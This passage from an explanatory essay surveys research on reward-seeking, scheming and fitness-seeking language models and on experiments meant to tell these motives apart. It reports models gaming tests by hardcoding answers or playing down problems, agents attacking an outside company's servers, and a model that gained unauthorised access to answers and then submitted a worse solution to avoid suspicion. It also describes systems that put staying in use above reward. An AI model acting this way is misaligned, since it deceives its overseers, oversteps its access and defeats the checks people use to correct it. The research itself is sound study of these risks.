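The case for the opposite view rests on the breadth of modern training. Developers train language models on many kinds of task with many different graders, the programs or models that score the outputs. Working out what the grader checks and then satisfying it raises the score in nearly all of these tasks, while a habit such as checking for empty inputs helps in only some.

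Suppose there are ten kinds of task and the model succeeds 100 times at each. Training can then reinforce a habit that helps with one kind up to 100 times, and the general strategy up to 1,000 times. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one kind of task carries over to the others, and that the model sometimes thinks about graders to begin with, which Turner came to accept about language models.

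Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the resulting systems fitness-seekers. They pursue success in training, or something very close to it, for its own sake. The best-known type is the reward-seeker, which pursues a high reward in the current episode. That reward may be the literal number in the training program or the score that a reward model would assign. A related type pursues only the return of its current action and ignores the rewards of earlier ones. The two types behave alike when the only reward comes at the end of each episode, as is usual for language models. An influence-seeker aims to remain in use and will give up reward to do so.

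The argument belongs to a wider approach, called the behavioral selection model, for working out which patterns of thought cause actions that help those same patterns survive training. The three candidates are fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. Schemers do well in training only because this helps them gain long-term power for some other goal. A kludge is a collection of separate habits that together score well. Redwood Research thinks that fitness-seeking may have an advantage over scheming, because a schemer also has to reason about why it should do well in training. That reasoning may gradually disappear if it never changes the schemer's behaviour in training.

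As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises, ideal versions of all these systems behave the same way in training. They can be told apart only by what they do elsewhere:

| What the system pursues | The grader and the user want different things | Developers truthfully offer it maximum reward for bad behaviour, and will reject it if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Follows the user | Declines |
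| A collection of habits | Carries on as before | Depends on the habits |
| Reward in the current episode | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| Remaining in use | Follows whichever will keep it in use | Declines |

The last column describes what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers could give a system real control over its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum, the way the ideal agents that seize their reward signal would. But the system might not believe the offer, and training it to pass the test may only teach it to distrust future offers.

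Redwood Research calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. When several motives score equally well, the selection argument doesn't determine which one a system will have. That depends on which one a network learns most easily. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with other systems, and that these processes might be the main cause of its motives.

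Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current systems, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly looks like fitness-seeking. Its examples are systems that write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data, or play down problems in their work. A system could do any of these things out of habit, so finding out why it does them requires an experiment.

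### What the experiments separate

An early experiment resembled Mikulik's maze. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and others trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This shows that the agent had not learned to pursue the coin, which was the source of its reward. It does not rule out that the agent wanted reward, because an agent that wanted reward and thought it came from reaching the end would also have run right.

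To separate the two, an experimenter has to change what the agent believes about its reward and keep everything else the same. The CoinRun agent probably had no such beliefs, but language models have them.

Most evidence about language models concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an honest program can't pass. On one set of these, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% of attempts. Versions of the model that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat when trained on the programming tasks.

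A model that cheats on a test might be pursuing the reward, trying to make the test pass, or repeating a trick. The results give weak evidence for tricks tied to a context. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it contains words like "grateful", the versions with rules still cheated less than the original model. If training had given them a general desire for high scores, it would probably have shown there too. But the rules might also be easier to apply to a thank-you note than to a program.

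In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and others. They first trained models on synthetic documents written for the purpose, then used reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the result as strong and consistent "emergent misalignment", meaning that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated situations.

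*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different outcome for a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The model learned ways to cheat that suited particular contexts, and it sometimes found new ones in new environments. But it didn't become broadly misaligned, and outside training it did little more than seek success or reward when they were fairly easy to get.

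Neither study separates reward-seeking from other explanations. Bad behaviour in situations where nothing is scored fits a change in the model's general character better than it fits reward-seeking. Seeking easy success fits both reward-seeking and a habit of looking for shortcuts. An experimenter could distinguish these two by convincing the model that a particular shortcut no longer affects its score, then checking whether the model still takes it.

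The same ambiguity affects incidents outside planned experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which had attacked an outside company's servers during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. That information would be useful both to a system pursuing reward and to one trying to complete the task but unsure what counted as completing it.

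### Looking for the grader inside the model

In 2026, Højmark and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's findings on signs of grader awareness in its models' internal activity. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

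The suppression experiment matters most of the three because it shows that the model uses the representation, though not what it uses it for. A student who reads the marking scheme to find out what a question means would also get lower marks without it, even if the student cared only about the subject. A more informative experiment would suppress the representation in tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If the model had been trying to satisfy the grader, its behaviour should then move towards what the user wants, but if it had only been using the grader as a source of information, there would be little reason to expect that change.

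According to Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that wanted only a high score would do this only if it expected a suspicious result to count against it. The incident suggests that the model wanted to avoid detection rather than get the highest possible score, though avoiding detection could serve reward, continued use or some other goal.

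### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI directly tested how a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. To change this belief, they trained the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

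Their basic experiment uses a choice of programming style that doesn't affect whether a program works, such as building a list with an explicit loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension.

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Another copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. Both copies write programs for the same tasks.
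4. The gap is the share of programs with comprehensions from the first copy minus the share from the second.

If the shares are 90% and 20%, the gap is +70 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader. A model that follows users has a negative gap. A fixed habit, such as always using comprehensions, gives a gap of zero.

The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. If they described only the grader's preferences, a model that wanted to please users might infer that users share them. Something like this happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started using them.

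To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that the training was too weak to overcome the unmodified model's existing lean towards the grader. Changes in the gap during training are therefore easier to interpret than its size at any one time.

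They measured such changes in OpenAI's o3, using four checkpoints saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their preferences between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but weaker and less certain on some others.

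In the next experiment, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the roles are reversed.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
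|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate was close to 87% before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion barely changed its behaviour, perhaps because it had already assumed this. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though the same documents claimed that the leadership wanted the task completed. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

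Training in reward hacking had a similar effect. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in a version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues didn't train either hacking version themselves.

These experiments come closest to separating the pursuit of reward from the pursuit of something correlated with it. Comprehensions have no natural connection with success, and the two copies of the model differ only in what they have read about who prefers what. Neither a fixed habit nor a desire to please users can explain the gap. The researchers matched the amounts of text and tried to match the tone, but the documents may still have made one party more vivid in ways the researchers didn't notice. The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested.

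A model might follow the grader's preferences because it treats them as the definition of good work, without wanting the score itself or having any interest in seizing control of it. A further experiment could test this by keeping the grader's stated preferences fixed and changing only whether its score has any effect. A model that wants the score should stop following the grader once the score has no effect, while one that has adopted the grader's standards should continue.

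Even a model that stopped might want reward only as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both follow the grader as long as it has power over them. A test could tell them apart by honestly offering each a maximum reward that would lead to its rejection. If both believed the offer, only the model that values approval for its own sake would accept.
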